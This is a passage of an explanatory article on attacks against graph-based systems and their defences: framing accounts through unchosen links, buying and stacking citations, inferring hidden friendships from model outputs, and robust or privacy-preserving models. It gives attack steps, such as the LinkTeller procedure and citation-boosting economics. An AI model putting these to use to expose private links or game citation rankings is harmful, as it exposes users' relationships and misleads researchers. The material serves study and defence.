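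Consent is also less clear-cut than the argument implies. Someone who accepts a friend request has chosen that friend but not the friend's other friends. Someone who notices 5,000 fake followers and doesn't remove them has hardly agreed to them. Other people choose whether to block or report an account, but they often do so in response to something its owner did. If 300 people who have never met report an account for threats, its owner probably made threats.

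So the argument depends mainly on whether links that users didn't choose are good evidence, and the platforms have a strong case that they are. Fraudsters do reuse phones and cards, and a platform that waited for each account in a ring to commit its own fraud would allow a new victim each time. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are fraudulent, and 40 per cent of the fraudsters share a device with a banned account, compared with 0.4 per cent of honest users. Suppose also that, whether or not they share a device, half of fraudsters and 1 per cent of honest users have a disputed payment.

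| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Share a device with a banned account | 400 | 396 |
| Share a device and have a disputed payment | 200 | 4 |

A shared device raises the chance of fraud from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. This is strong evidence, but if a platform suspends every account with such a link, half of the people it suspends are innocent. The evidence gets weaker once attackers know the platform relies on it. If they attach such a link to another 400 honest accounts, only a third of the linked accounts are fraudulent. A link that the account holder didn't choose can therefore justify a closer look, a request for proof of identity or a short delay to a payment, but it can't justify a suspension by itself.

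Requiring other evidence reduces the number of innocent people in the example from 396 to 4. It also lets half of the linked fraudsters go, at least until more evidence against them appears. The requirement works only if the other evidence is independent of the link. An attacker who can attach a false link to a seller may also be able to buy from the seller and dispute the payment.

Another remedy is to count only links that the target made, which would stop purchased followers and spam links from hurting it. But a platform would have to apply the rule at every step, or attackers could still harm the target by linking to accounts it follows. The rule can't work for abuse reports, because they come from other accounts.

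Platforms can instead discount signals that are easy to produce. CyberScoop reports that the Twitter user who complained about botnets in 2023 suggested counting blocks, mutes and reports only from accounts with a blue check mark. This would make an attack more expensive, but it would also ignore most ordinary victims of harassment, and a paid badge doesn't prove that its owner is acting independently. A platform could give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct, as long as someone other than the crowd decides which reports were correct. The Community Notes filter had no such outside check, and it failed once hostile raters could sway the result.

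Of these remedies, only appeals can help an account after the platform has penalised it by mistake. The target has to know about a link to contest it, but the platform wants to keep its methods secret. The platform could show the evidence to an independent reviewer, who can ask Anna where she was when somebody used the shared connection, without telling her how the detector found it. The review also has to be quick, because a seller can miss a whole Christmas season while she waits, and if X takes two days to restore a note, most of the people who saw the post will have seen it without the note.

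## Manipulating citation graphs and the rankings built on them

A researcher can't refuse a citation, just as a website owner can't refuse a spam link. But a citation usually helps the recipient, so people who manipulate citation graphs mostly try to promote a target rather than frame one. Their methods have little in common with most laboratory attacks on citation graphs.

### Test beds and working rankings

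Cora, CiteSeer and ogbn-arxiv (a larger graph of computer science papers) are fixed datasets that researchers use to test how well models predict a paper's topic. Nettack's direct attack made a model misclassify almost every target in Cora-ML, but hardly anyone would gain from having a paper assigned to the wrong topic. Researchers use these graphs as public substitutes for private ones, such as a graph of a bank's payments.

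Citation indexes, by contrast, affect people's careers. Google Scholar, Scopus and the Web of Science count the citations that papers and authors receive, and Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science, also uses its counts to rank journals. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, surveyed academics at ten highly ranked universities about how they judge candidates for jobs and promotions. Most said they consider citation counts, and over 60 per cent of that group get the counts mainly from Google Scholar. But only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, and people who care about citations may have been more likely to answer.

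These rankings are computed by counting citations, without a trained model. A paper's citation count is the number of links that point to it. An author's h-index is the largest number h for which h of the author's papers have at least h citations each. Neither measure depends on the content of the citing papers. When Lei and colleagues added readable fake papers to a citation dataset, a topic classifier lost only a few percentage points of accuracy, but a citation index that accepted the same papers would count every one of their references in full.

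### What a citation attacker can change

An attacker on a citation index can do much less to the graph than most benchmark attacks allow.

| Change | Benchmark attack | Attack on a citation index |
|---|---|---|
| Add a new paper that cites the target | Possible in injection attacks | Possible, without the target's consent |
| Add a link between two existing papers | Usually possible | Only by revising one's own paper |
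| Delete a citation | Usually possible | Hardly ever |
| Change the target's words | Usually possible | Only if the attacker wrote the target |

Benchmark attacks also tend to ignore the direction of citations. Xu and colleagues use an undirected graph, in which every link runs both ways. Suppose an attacker writes a paper in 2026 that cites one Tara published in 2015. Message passing then carries the new paper's words into the representation of Tara's paper and may change its predicted topic. If the model passed data only from cited papers to the papers that cite them, nothing written in 2026 could affect a paper from 2015. A topic classifier could adopt this restriction, probably with some loss of accuracy, but a citation index can't because it counts incoming citations.

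Adding a paper that cites the target is an injection attack. It is also a direct attack because it gives the target a new link. Indirect attacks cannot change a plain citation count, which depends only on the papers that cite the target. Under a ranking like PageRank, an attacker can also promote the target indirectly by citing the papers that cite it.

### Planting and buying citations

Researchers have shown for more than 15 years that Google Scholar counts citations from worthless papers. In 2010, an invented scientist named Ike Antkare became one of the most highly cited in the world. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) got the service to index false papers, which inflated the citation counts of real authors and journals (*The Google Scholar Experiment*). An earlier account of the experiment, *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*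 (2012), explains that the papers' author didn't exist and that the team later deleted the false citations from their own profiles. In 2024, a cat named Larry Richardson had a well-cited Google Scholar profile. *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (Richardson, 2025) reports that the service still appeared to have taken no action.

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the demonstration with a language model. They used ChatGPT to write 20 articles about fake news by a fictional author at a fictional university, and tried to upload them to four preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. They couldn't open an account on arXiv, which requires either an email address from a research institution or an endorsement from another scientist. ResearchGate accepted the articles immediately, and OSF and Authorea accepted them after two days. Authorea deleted them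 two weeks later, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

Google Scholar credited the fictional author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which is what 20 papers would produce if each cited the other 19. It ranked him 36th among scientists who listed fake news as an interest. Some of the references were to papers the team had never written, and Google Scholar counted those too.

The team then bought citations for the same author from a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster" and charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. Ibrahim and colleagues paid for 50 and named ten papers to receive them. Four papers containing the citations appeared 33 days after the purchase, and a fifth appeared after 40 days. Four of the five discussed the politics of fake news but were published in a single special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry.

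Buying citations at $6 each is a cheap way for an author with few citations to raise their h-index. Suppose an author's ten most-cited papers have five citations each, which gives an h-index of 5. If the five bought papers each cite all ten, every paper rises to ten citations and the h-index doubles. The same purchase would make almost no difference to an author with thousands of citations.

The bought citations were easy to recognise for anyone who opened the papers. Two of the five papers cited none of their listed references in the main text, and the other three left between 69 and 90 per cent uncited. The company also seemed to serve several customers at once, since another author received the same 18 citations from all five papers. But a reader who sees only a total on a profile page has no reason to open the papers, and Google Scholar doesn't list a paper's references.

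It is unclear how many scientists buy citations. Ibrahim and colleagues collected about 1.6 million profiles, narrowed them down to 114 with highly irregular patterns and studied five of the most extreme. One had 45 citations from each of 45 papers, all in the same year. This search would have missed someone who buys 50 citations a year.

A stricter index removes much of the benefit. In their peak year, the five suspicious authors had 96 per cent fewer citations on Scopus, which accepts only selected journals, than on Google Scholar, compared with 43 per cent fewer for similar authors with ordinary profiles. Selection isn't a complete defence, though, as the company claimed that 14 of the 22 journals it used were in Scopus.

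### Journals that cite each other

Journals also have a reason to collect citations, because universities often treat a journal's impact factor as a sign of its quality. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines the impact factor as the citations in one year to everything the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews from those two years. A journal with 100 such papers and 200 citations has an impact factor of 2.0. Another 90 citations from a different journal would raise it to 2.9.

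Citation stacking is an unusually high rate of citation from one journal (the donor) to another (the recipient), concentrated in the two years that count toward the recipient's impact factor. To detect it, Clarivate calculates the donor's share of the recipient's citations and checks how many of the donor's references fall within those years. It also looks for individual items in the donor that cite almost nothing else. It exempts new journals, because everything they have published is recent.

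Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) describes two pairs of journals in which a donor journal supplied citations to a recipient. In the first pair, *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31 per cent of the citations in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83 per cent of its references to that journal were to papers from the two years that counted towards the impact factor. In the second pair, the donor supplied 17 per cent of the recipient's citations. Clarivate withheld the impact factors of all four journals.

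The table shows how many journals lost their impact factors in each annual release for stacking or excessive self-citation. The figures come from Retraction Watch (2024, 2025), a news site that covers scientific misconduct, and *Sesión D5* (Delgado, 2026), a Clarivate training session held in July 2026.

| Release | Journals suppressed |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
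| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20 |
| 2026 | 8 |

Clarivate suppressed eight of 22,643 journals in 2026, or about one in 2,800. Four of the 20 suppressions in 2025 were for citation stacking, but Delgado doesn't break down the 2026 figure by type. The yearly counts are a poor measure of manipulation because Clarivate changed its method for self-citation in 2020 and added 7,200 journals in 2024, and because journals that learn the thresholds can stay below them.

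Clarivate can also act outside this annual process. In March 2026, its Web of Science stopped adding new content from several surgery journals. According to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*, this came a week after the outlet reported that mandatory citation of reporting guidelines had inflated the impact factor of the *International Journal of Surgery*. Such a rule can inflate citation counts without fake papers, because it makes genuine authors add the citations.

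Clarivate withholds an impact factor for one year and says that it doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A journal that receives stacked citations can therefore lose its impact factor even if its editors had no part in the stacking. In principle, somebody could frame a rival journal this way. The attack would be difficult because the attacker would have to control another journal or place many references in it, and the rival's publisher can appeal before the release.

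### Telling a ring from a specialty

Methods for finding citation rings look for patterns that independent authors are unlikely to produce. Ibrahim and colleagues propose the c²-index, which is the largest number n for which n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. They then multiply this index by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers. A scientist with a c²-index of 40 who gets a tenth of their citations from those 40 papers has an adjusted index of 4.

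They calculated this index for authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of over 200 million papers. Four scientists involved in public scandals over citations, peer review or publishing all scored above 5, while no Nobel laureate scored above 2, but four is a very small sample. In total, 485 scientists scored 5 or more, and the study doesn't establish how many of the others had done anything wrong, so the false positive rate is unknown.

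The index also misses small purchases. Suppose an author has 200 genuine citations, no more than four from any one paper, and buys 50 more from five papers. The c²-index is 5 and those five papers supply a fifth of the author's 250 citations, so the adjusted index is only 1.

In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) looked for papers with identical reference lists. They collected the 2,988 papers uploaded by five accounts they suspected of selling citations, and found 240 groups of papers with the same references. One author's 436 citations included 224 from such groups.

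The team ran the same search on almost 35,000 physics papers and found 309 groups, most of them small. That is about nine per 1,000 papers, compared with 80 on ResearchGate. The physics dataset leaves out references to papers outside it, which makes some different reference lists look identical and probably raises its figure. But the ResearchGate data may have a similar fault, because the team captured only about a quarter of the references and citations. They also started from accounts they already suspected, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on an ordinary collection.

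Both methods can flag legitimate communities. Researchers in a small specialty read the same few journals and cite the same founding papers, often together. Some Nobel laureates have c²-indices above 40 before the adjustment, because many papers cite a whole series of their works. In 2018, Clarivate suppressed three economic history journals. Phil Davis argued on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that the suppression revealed more about Clarivate's methods than about manipulation.

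*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (2020) presents CIDRE, a method that estimates how many citations journals would exchange simply because they belong to the same fields, then looks for groups that exchange far more. Suppose a history journal makes 500 references a year to five similar journals in its field. About 100 to each would be normal, so if one of them receives 400, CIDRE would treat roughly 300 as excess. A method that looked only for closely connected journals would pick out the whole field.

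For 2019, CIDRE found seven groups that Clarivate had not banned, in which each journal received more than 30 per cent of its citations from other members. The study does not call them cartels, because that would require independent evidence and some unusual patterns have other causes. Clarivate's list is the obvious standard for testing such a method, but it is also based on citation patterns, so a method that agrees with it may repeat its mistakes about small fields.

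Ibrahim and colleagues point out a more basic limit, that the graph doesn't record payments. Even a correctly identified ring doesn't show who ordered it. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes false preprints that seemed designed to inflate somebody's citation count. Nobody knows who uploaded them, and the researchers cited most often in them have denied any involvement and say they reported the articles themselves. A seller might also hide its customers by citing people who paid nothing.

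### Machine-written papers and the tools that rank them

Language models have already changed how people produce these papers. Many of the recent ResearchGate uploads appear to be machine-written, and Erdoğan and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 of the 2,988 uploads served to boost citations. The rest seem to have made the accounts look credible. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that the people behind the network of false preprints used language models to rephrase genuine research. According to ALPSP, an association of publishers, companies that used to sell whole papers are starting to sell citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50, perhaps because authors can now generate a paper themselves.

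Language models also make the structural checks easier to evade. The company that Ibrahim and colleagues paid put 50 citations into five papers, which left a clear pattern. If a language model instead writes 50 papers, each can cite the customer once and fill the rest of its bibliography with relevant work that differs from paper to paper.

The false papers would still have few citations from genuine ones, just as false accounts have few genuine followers. An index could therefore give less weight to citations from papers that no established author has cited, but this would also discount citations from most genuine new papers.

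Invented references are a separate problem. ALPSP reports that one in 277 papers had at least one in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025. Most are probably mistakes by a language model and usually benefit nobody. But a made-up title with a real person's name on it could add to that person's citation count, since Google Scholar counted such references for the fictional author.

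Planted citations could also affect paper recommenders. Some suggest papers that other authors often cite together with the one a reader is viewing. Suppose a paper in a narrow field has 12 citations, and no other paper shares more than four of them. Someone who bought five papers citing both this paper and their own would put their own at the top of the list. A famous paper with thousands of citations would be much harder to exploit this way.

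An AI research assistant that ranks its search results by citation count would have the same weakness. Recent papers on a narrow topic often have only a few citations each, so five more could move a paper from the middle of the results to the top. A user who asks for a summary of the leading work might never see which papers it was based on, or which papers cite those. Ibrahim et al. and Erdoğan et al. measured citation counts and reference lists, not what such tools recommend, so their studies can't show how often this happens.

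An assistant could also be better than a person at catching planted citations, if its designers gave it the full text. It could check whether each reference is cited in the main text, which would have exposed all five of the papers that Ibrahim and colleagues bought. Sellers could respond by having a language model write a sentence around each reference, and the assistant would then have to judge whether the sentence belonged there.

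## Inferring hidden links and traits from a model's answers

The links in a citation index are public, but many people hide their friend lists, and hardly anyone publishes their payments. A graph model that uses hidden links can reveal them. If Vic's data affect the model's answer for Tara, that answer contains some information about Vic and about how the two are connected. An attacker can infer this information if he sees enough of the model's answers, without changing anyone's result.

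He may want to find out one of three things:

- whether two people are linked (link inference)
- what private trait someone has, such as their politics or health (attribute inference)
- whether someone's data was used to train the model (membership inference)

### Similar answers suggest a link

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced link stealing. Message passing mixes the data of linked nodes, so the model tends to give them similar class probabilities. The attacker collects these probabilities for two nodes, measures the distance between the two sets, and guesses that the nodes are linked if the distance is small.

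Xinlei He and colleagues tested eight versions of the attack, which differ in what else the attacker knows. The attacker may have the nodes' own data, some of the real links, or a different graph to practise on. The eight datasets were three citation graphs and five chemical ones, so none contained friendships. The table gives the AUC for one graph of each type. Here, the AUC is the chance that a random linked pair looks more alike to the attacker than a random unlinked pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

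| What the attacker has | CiteSeer (citations) | ENZYMES (chemistry) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| The answers and the most useful other graph | 0.965 | 0.747 |
| The answers and half of the real links | 0.973 | 0.882 |
| The answers, half of the links and the nodes' own data | 0.981 | 0.891 |

The model's answers account for only part of this result. On CiteSeer, comparing the papers' own data without those answers already scored 0.878, because papers on similar subjects tend to cite each other.

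The scores also make the attack look more practical than it is. When He and colleagues sorted the CiteSeer pairs into two groups automatically, they found 99 per cent of the links, and 79 per cent of the pairs they picked out were really linked. But they tested equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so the attack must also have picked out about 27 per cent of the unlinked ones. A network of 1,000 accounts with five friends each on average contains 2,500 friendships and 497,000 pairs who aren't friends. At the same rates, an attacker would find nearly all the friendships along with about 132,500 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the guesses would be right. With a stricter threshold, the attacker would make fewer false guesses but miss more friendships.

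### Watching whose answer moves

*LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes a more active attack. One department of a company, Alice, holds the social graph, and another, Bob, holds data on what users do. Company rules forbid Alice to share the graph with Bob, so Alice trains a model on both sets of data. Bob can then send Alice users' features and get back class probabilities. Wu and colleagues based this arrangement on a real internet company.

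Bob can recover links from Alice's answers as follows:

1. He sends the features of all the users he is interested in and records the answers.
2. He multiplies one user's features by slightly more than 1 and sends everything again.
3. He measures how far each other user's answer has moved, which gives the changed user's influence on them.
4. He repeats steps 2 and 3 for every user, ranks all pairs by influence, and guesses that the top pairs are linked. He has to estimate how many links there are.

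The attack works because a node outside another's receptive field has no influence on it at all. In the earlier example, Tara and Vic are connected only through their friend Umar. Suppose Bob raises Vic's value from 1 to 1.01. Without trained parameters, the answers change by these amounts:

| Account | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Umar | 0.0041 | 0.0034 |
| Tara | 0 | 0.0017 |

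With one round of message passing, only the model's answers for Vic's friends change, so Bob can read the links directly. With two rounds, Tara's answer also changes, but only half as much as Umar's, so Bob would rank the real friendship first. Answers for anyone three or more links from Vic would stay the same, which rules out most pairs in a large network.

The ranking can fail for popular accounts. The same calculation gives an influence of about 0.005 between two friends who each have 20 friends and none in common. It gives 0.22 between two strangers whose only friends are the same two people, if those two people have no other friends, so Bob would wrongly rank the strangers far above the friends.

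Wu and colleagues trained a model on Spanish users of the streaming site Twitch to predict whether a streamer uses explicit language, then attacked it on users in other countries. They also attacked a model of protein interactions. They sampled 500 nodes at a time and assumed that Bob, the attacker, knew roughly how many links there were. Each table cell gives the share of his guesses that were right, then the share of links he found.

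| Graph | Nodes with few links | Random nodes | Nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, Russia | 79%, 93% | 72%, 79% | 90%, 66% |
| Twitch, France | 93%, 93% | 84%, 78% | 83%, 81% |
| Proteins | 99%, 89% | 90%, 92% | 98%, 85% |

These results are much stronger evidence than the AUC scores for link stealing, because Wu and colleagues tested every pair of nodes in each sample, and nearly all of those pairs were unlinked. A version of He and colleagues' attack with similar access found almost no links in these tests. Wu and colleagues' attack was less reliable on Flickr, a graph of images. Even when Bob guessed only a quarter as many links as existed, just 15 per cent of his guesses about well-connected nodes were right.

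Bob has to submit altered data for other people and get exact probabilities back, but he doesn't need to know the model's design or any of the links. He also has to send almost the same query hundreds of times, which Alice could notice or limit. An outsider may be able to change only his own account. *GRID* (2025) describes a variant in which the attacker first adds a node linked to one of the two people whose friendship he wants to test. In a model with two rounds, changes to that node can affect the results only for that person and that person's friends, so the attacker checks whether the other person's result changes.

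### Rebuilding whole graphs and deleted links

Later attacks target links that the first methods missed. Zhang (2024), in *LinkThief*, points out that those methods overlook linked nodes when the model's answers for them are dissimilar, and adds information about the typical structure around a link. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that a model's answers can expose links that ordinary link prediction wouldn't suggest.

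*Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most recent attacks, which tries to rebuild the entire training graph. The attacker starts with a candidate graph, runs the model on it, and compares the results with those from the real graph, including any intermediate representations he has obtained. He then adjusts the candidate so that its results match the real ones more closely. In the example above, a candidate that links Vic to Tara instead of Umar would give Tara a value of 0.41 after one round. Her real value is 0, so the attacker would reject that candidate.

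Zhou and colleagues report more accurate reconstruction than earlier methods across nine datasets, with the largest relative gains where linked nodes tend to differ. This weakens the idea that a graph without homophily is safe. The amount of leakage depends on the combination of graph and model, and in some models the intermediate representations leak more than the final answers. But the attacker must be able to run the trained model on his own graphs, which is far more access than Bob has.

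Deleting a friendship may not remove all traces of it. Some companies may use "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to remove the effect of deleted data without retraining it from scratch. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents an attack that tries to recover the deleted links from the adjusted model's answers and partial knowledge of the remaining graph. *Lethe* (2026) uses link stealing and LinkTeller to check whether unlearning has worked. LinkTeller alone would be a weak check because no influence can pass along a link that the company has removed from the graph the model uses, even if the link still affects the trained parameters.

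### Guessing a trait from friends

An attacker can often infer a trait without a model. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the simplest method, which is to guess the trait most common among the target's neighbours. This works for private traits because of homophily, which also makes graph models accurate.

Suppose Tara hides which of two equally popular parties she supports, but four of her five friends openly support the same one. If friends agree 80 per cent of the time and each is independent evidence, each friend who supports a party multiplies the odds that Tara supports it by 4. The fifth friend cancels out one of the four, so the odds that Tara supports the majority's party are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If friends agree only 60 per cent of the time, the probability is 77 per cent. Real friends aren't independent,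 so both figures are too high, and the method fails for traits that friends don't tend to share.

Tara's privacy settings don't control any of this evidence. She can hide her party and her list of friends, but she still appears on Umar's list if he leaves it public, and she can't hide what he says about himself. Even if all her friends hid their lists, an attacker with access to a model's answers might recover some of the links. Tara could ask her friends to hide their politics, or she could unfriend them. *Taipan* (2026) presents an attack that infers several sensitive traits at once using only other graphs, without querying the target model.

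A model can also reveal information that Tara shares with the platform but hides from other people. In a second method the audit describes, the attacker adds a node linked to the target and infers the target's label from the model's scores for the new node. If Tara is the new account's only neighbour and the model takes a plain average of the two, half of the new account's value after one round comes from her. Tara could refuse a friend request but might not be able to refuse a follow. An attack through a follow works only if the model passes data from the followed account to the follower.

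### Was this account in the training data?

Models are often more confident about the examples they trained on, and membership inference uses this difference to identify those examples. In the version that the audit tests, the attacker trains a surrogate model, then trains a classifier to distinguish the surrogate's scores for nodes inside and outside its training set. The attacker then applies this classifier to the real model's scores. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman et al., 2025) derives the best possible decision rule for nodes in a graph, and its approximation of that rule outperforms earlier attacks based on classifiers.

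Learning that Tara's account was somewhere in a social network's graph reveals almost nothing, since nearly every account was. The list of labelled examples is more sensitive. If a bank trained a model only on customers it had investigated for fraud, learning that Tara was on that list would reveal that the bank had investigated her.

Hiding the scores doesn't necessarily prevent this. The attack in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Dai and Lu, 2025) uses only the predicted class. It alters an example slightly in many ways and checks how often the prediction stays the same, since predictions for training examples tend to be more stable. The attack was right up to 82.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as attacks that use probabilities. However, each example was an entire small graph, which an attacker can alter freely before submitting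 it. He can't do that to the part of a large network around Tara's account.

### Hiding a link in noise

The main formal defence against link inference is edge-level differential privacy. It limits how much any single link can change what an observer sees. Take two graphs, A and A′, that are identical except for one link. A randomised procedure M has this protection at level ε if, for every set S of possible results,

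Pr[M(A) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(A′) in S]

With ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with the link as without it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. This limit holds even if the attacker knows every other link in the graph. It also holds for any number of questions if the company adds noise to the graph once, before training, and uses that same noisy graph for every answer.

One way to get this protection is to randomise the record of whether each pair of accounts is linked. With ε = 1, the company records each pair correctly with probability 0.73 and wrongly with probability 0.27, a ratio of about 2.72. In the network of 1,000 accounts, this keeps about 1,830 of the 2,500 friendships but adds about 133,700 false ones. Only 1.4 per cent of the links in the noisy graph are real. This makes it hard for someone who steals the graph to identify friendships, but the model also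 has to learn from these mostly false links.

Wu and colleagues propose adding random noise to every entry in the table of links and keeping only the largest entries, roughly as many as there were real links, based on a slightly noisy count. This prevents the flood of false links, although many of the links kept are still wrong. *PriDyG* (2026) instead adds noise to the sum of data that each node receives from its neighbours. If the model limits the size of every contribution to 1, removing a friendship changes each friend's sum by at most 1, so the noise has to cover a total change of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

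Wu and colleagues also prove that, on average, the share of an attacker's guesses that are correct can't exceed e^ε times the share of pairs that are linked. If one pair in 200 is linked, the limit is 1.4 per cent at ε = 1. It reaches 100 per cent at about ε = 5.3 and guarantees nothing beyond that. In their tests, LinkTeller still worked in some cases when ε was above 5, so a company can truthfully advertise differential privacy while barely protecting its users' friendships.

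*EdgeRefine* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a surprisingly small loss of accuracy. Its method randomises every pair, then uses shared neighbours to estimate which links are real. With ε between 0.5 and 3.5, a graph convolutional network classified 72 to 73 per cent of papers in Cora correctly. The paper's measure of preserved accuracy suggests that the noise lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. On another dataset, ACM, the loss was about 2 points.

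These figures probably understate how much accuracy a service that depends on its graph would lose. By default, EdgeRefine keeps only 1 per cent as many links as the original graph had, or 50 for a graph with 5,000 links. A model with so few links has to rely mostly on each paper's own data, which would explain why its accuracy barely changed as the noise decreased. The strongest competing method, Blink, became less accurate with less noise, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its keeping more links. On these datasets, discarding nearly all the links may be better than using noisy ones. Pinterest could hardly discard that many without losing most of the accuracy that its graph adds.

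Differential privacy for single links also doesn't hide everything about a person. The protection weakens as the attacker asks about more links together, so at ε = 1 the factor for all five of Tara's friendships is e^5, or about 148. It doesn't stop anyone from inferring her politics from publicly known friends, and it isn't designed to hide whether her account was in the data.

### Who gets to see the scores

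*Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that attacks on a model's answers typically assume an open interface that anyone can query. Ordinary social network users rarely have one. Tara sees a list of suggested friends, and a fraudster sees that his account has stopped working, but neither can look up the model's class probabilities for an account of their choice. A suspension also reflects fixed rules and human decisions, so it is a poor substitute for the model's score.

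The more plausible attackers are business partners and other departments. In an example from He and colleagues, a social network uses an outside company's tool to detect fake accounts and sends that company the model's scores so that it can fix errors. Bob, the attacker in Wu and colleagues' example, works with Alice. Snapchat reuses the representations from its friend recommender in other models, so a team that works on one of those models might hold numbers computed from friendships it isn't allowed to see. Access to such numbers deserves the same controls as access to the friend lists.

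Sharing fewer scores gives only limited protection. When He and colleagues gave the attacker only the two highest probabilities for each node, along with half of the links, the AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.958 on CiteSeer and from 0.961 to 0.855 on a chemical graph called AIDS. A partner who only needs to know which accounts to block could receive a yes or no for each account, which would leave an attacker very little to compare. But a partner who has to find out why the detector made a mistake would probably need the scores.

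## What defences of the model achieve

Hiding a model's scores makes an attack harder to plan, but the model still processes whatever accounts, links and text the attacker adds. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that predict correctly even when part of the graph is false. Some defences remove suspicious links or limit how much a minority of neighbours can change the result. Others train the model on attacked graphs. A few come with a robustness certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a prediction.

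### Removing suspicious links

Attacks such as Nettack tend to link nodes that have little in common, and several defences look for such links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes the main designs. Before the model runs, Jaccard-GCN compares the two nodes joined by each link and deletes the link if their similarity is too low. The similarity is the number of features that both nodes have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two papers each contain ten words from the vocabulary and share two of them, their similarity is 2/18, or 0.11. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison in every round of message passing, using the nodes' current representations.

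SVD-GCN replaces the table of links with an approximation that keeps only the broadest patterns, such as large communities, because Nettack's forged links mostly affect the finer detail. It does not use the nodes' contents.

An attacker who knows any of these rules can evade it by choosing links that pass it, as Chen and colleagues did when they made false nodes resemble their neighbours. The filters also delete honest links where homophily is weak. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* tested GNNGuard on Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, and GNNGuard removed every link. It then recorded an error rate of zero under attack because it no longer used the graph, so attacks on the links could not succeed.

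A recommender can reduce the influence of suspicious users instead of deleting links. GraphRfi does this with a built-in fraud detector, which learns from users already labelled as genuine or fake. In *Trustworthy Graph Learning*, Lai (2025) defeated GraphRfi with an attack called MetaC and attributed the failure to GraphRfi's reliance on correct labels, which are hard to get. Lai's replacement treats the labels as uncertain. It estimates how likely each user is to be fake and reduces the weight of that user's ratings accordingly.

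### Taking the median of the neighbours

A robust average limits the effect of unusual neighbours without deciding which of them are false. In the earlier example, B starts at 1, its honest neighbour T starts at 1, and k attackers linked to B start at −1. The table shows B's value after one round, first if the detector takes the mean of the values of B and its neighbours, and then if it takes the median.

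| Attackers at B | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −1 |

The median excludes a single attacker completely, but three attackers are a majority of the group, so the median excludes the honest accounts instead. This leaves B worse off than the mean would.

The median protects T more than it protects B, provided T has other friends. If B is T's only friend, three attackers at B lower T's score to 0, compared with 0.40 under the mean. But if T has just one other honest friend, two of the three values in T's group are 1, and no number of attackers at B can change T's median. Under the mean, seven attackers were enough to get T flagged. The median also stops the attack through two of T's four friends, because three of the five values in T's group are unaffected. To succeed, the attacker would have to surround a third friend.

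Real models need a version of the median that works on long lists of numbers and that training can adjust smoothly. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) found that taking a separate median for each number was too slow. It proposes the Soft Medoid, a weighted average in which a neighbour counts for less the further it is from all the others. With one attacker at B, each of the two honest values is at a total distance of 2 from the others, and the attacker's value is at 4. If the weights fall exponentially with total distance, the honest values get weights of 0.47 each and the attacker's gets 0.06, so the result is 0.87. With three attackers, it is −0.83. Like the median, the Soft Medoid resists a minority of attackers but fails against a majority, though both effects are slightly milder.

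### Training on attacked graphs

In adversarial training, the model learns from graphs that somebody has already attacked. The aim is to find the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over G′ in B(G) of Σ ℓ(f_θ(G′)_i, y_i) ]

Here G is the original graph, B(G) is the set of graphs an attacker could produce within a given budget, and ℓ measures the error between the model's prediction for node i and the correct label y_i. Nobody can check every graph in B(G), so training alternates between attacking the current model and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error on the attacked graph.

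Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found a flaw in earlier tests of adversarial training. Researchers had trained each model on the same graph they later attacked, including the nodes they would use for testing. A model could then get a perfect score for robustness by storing the original graph and using it in place of the attacked one. Such a model would ignore every friendship added after training, whether false or genuine.

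Earlier models had benefited from a milder form of the same leak. In self-training, a first model labels the test nodes on the clean graph, and the final model learns from those labels. On Cora, self-training alone produced most of the robustness that earlier work had credited to adversarial training. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes made the model less robust.

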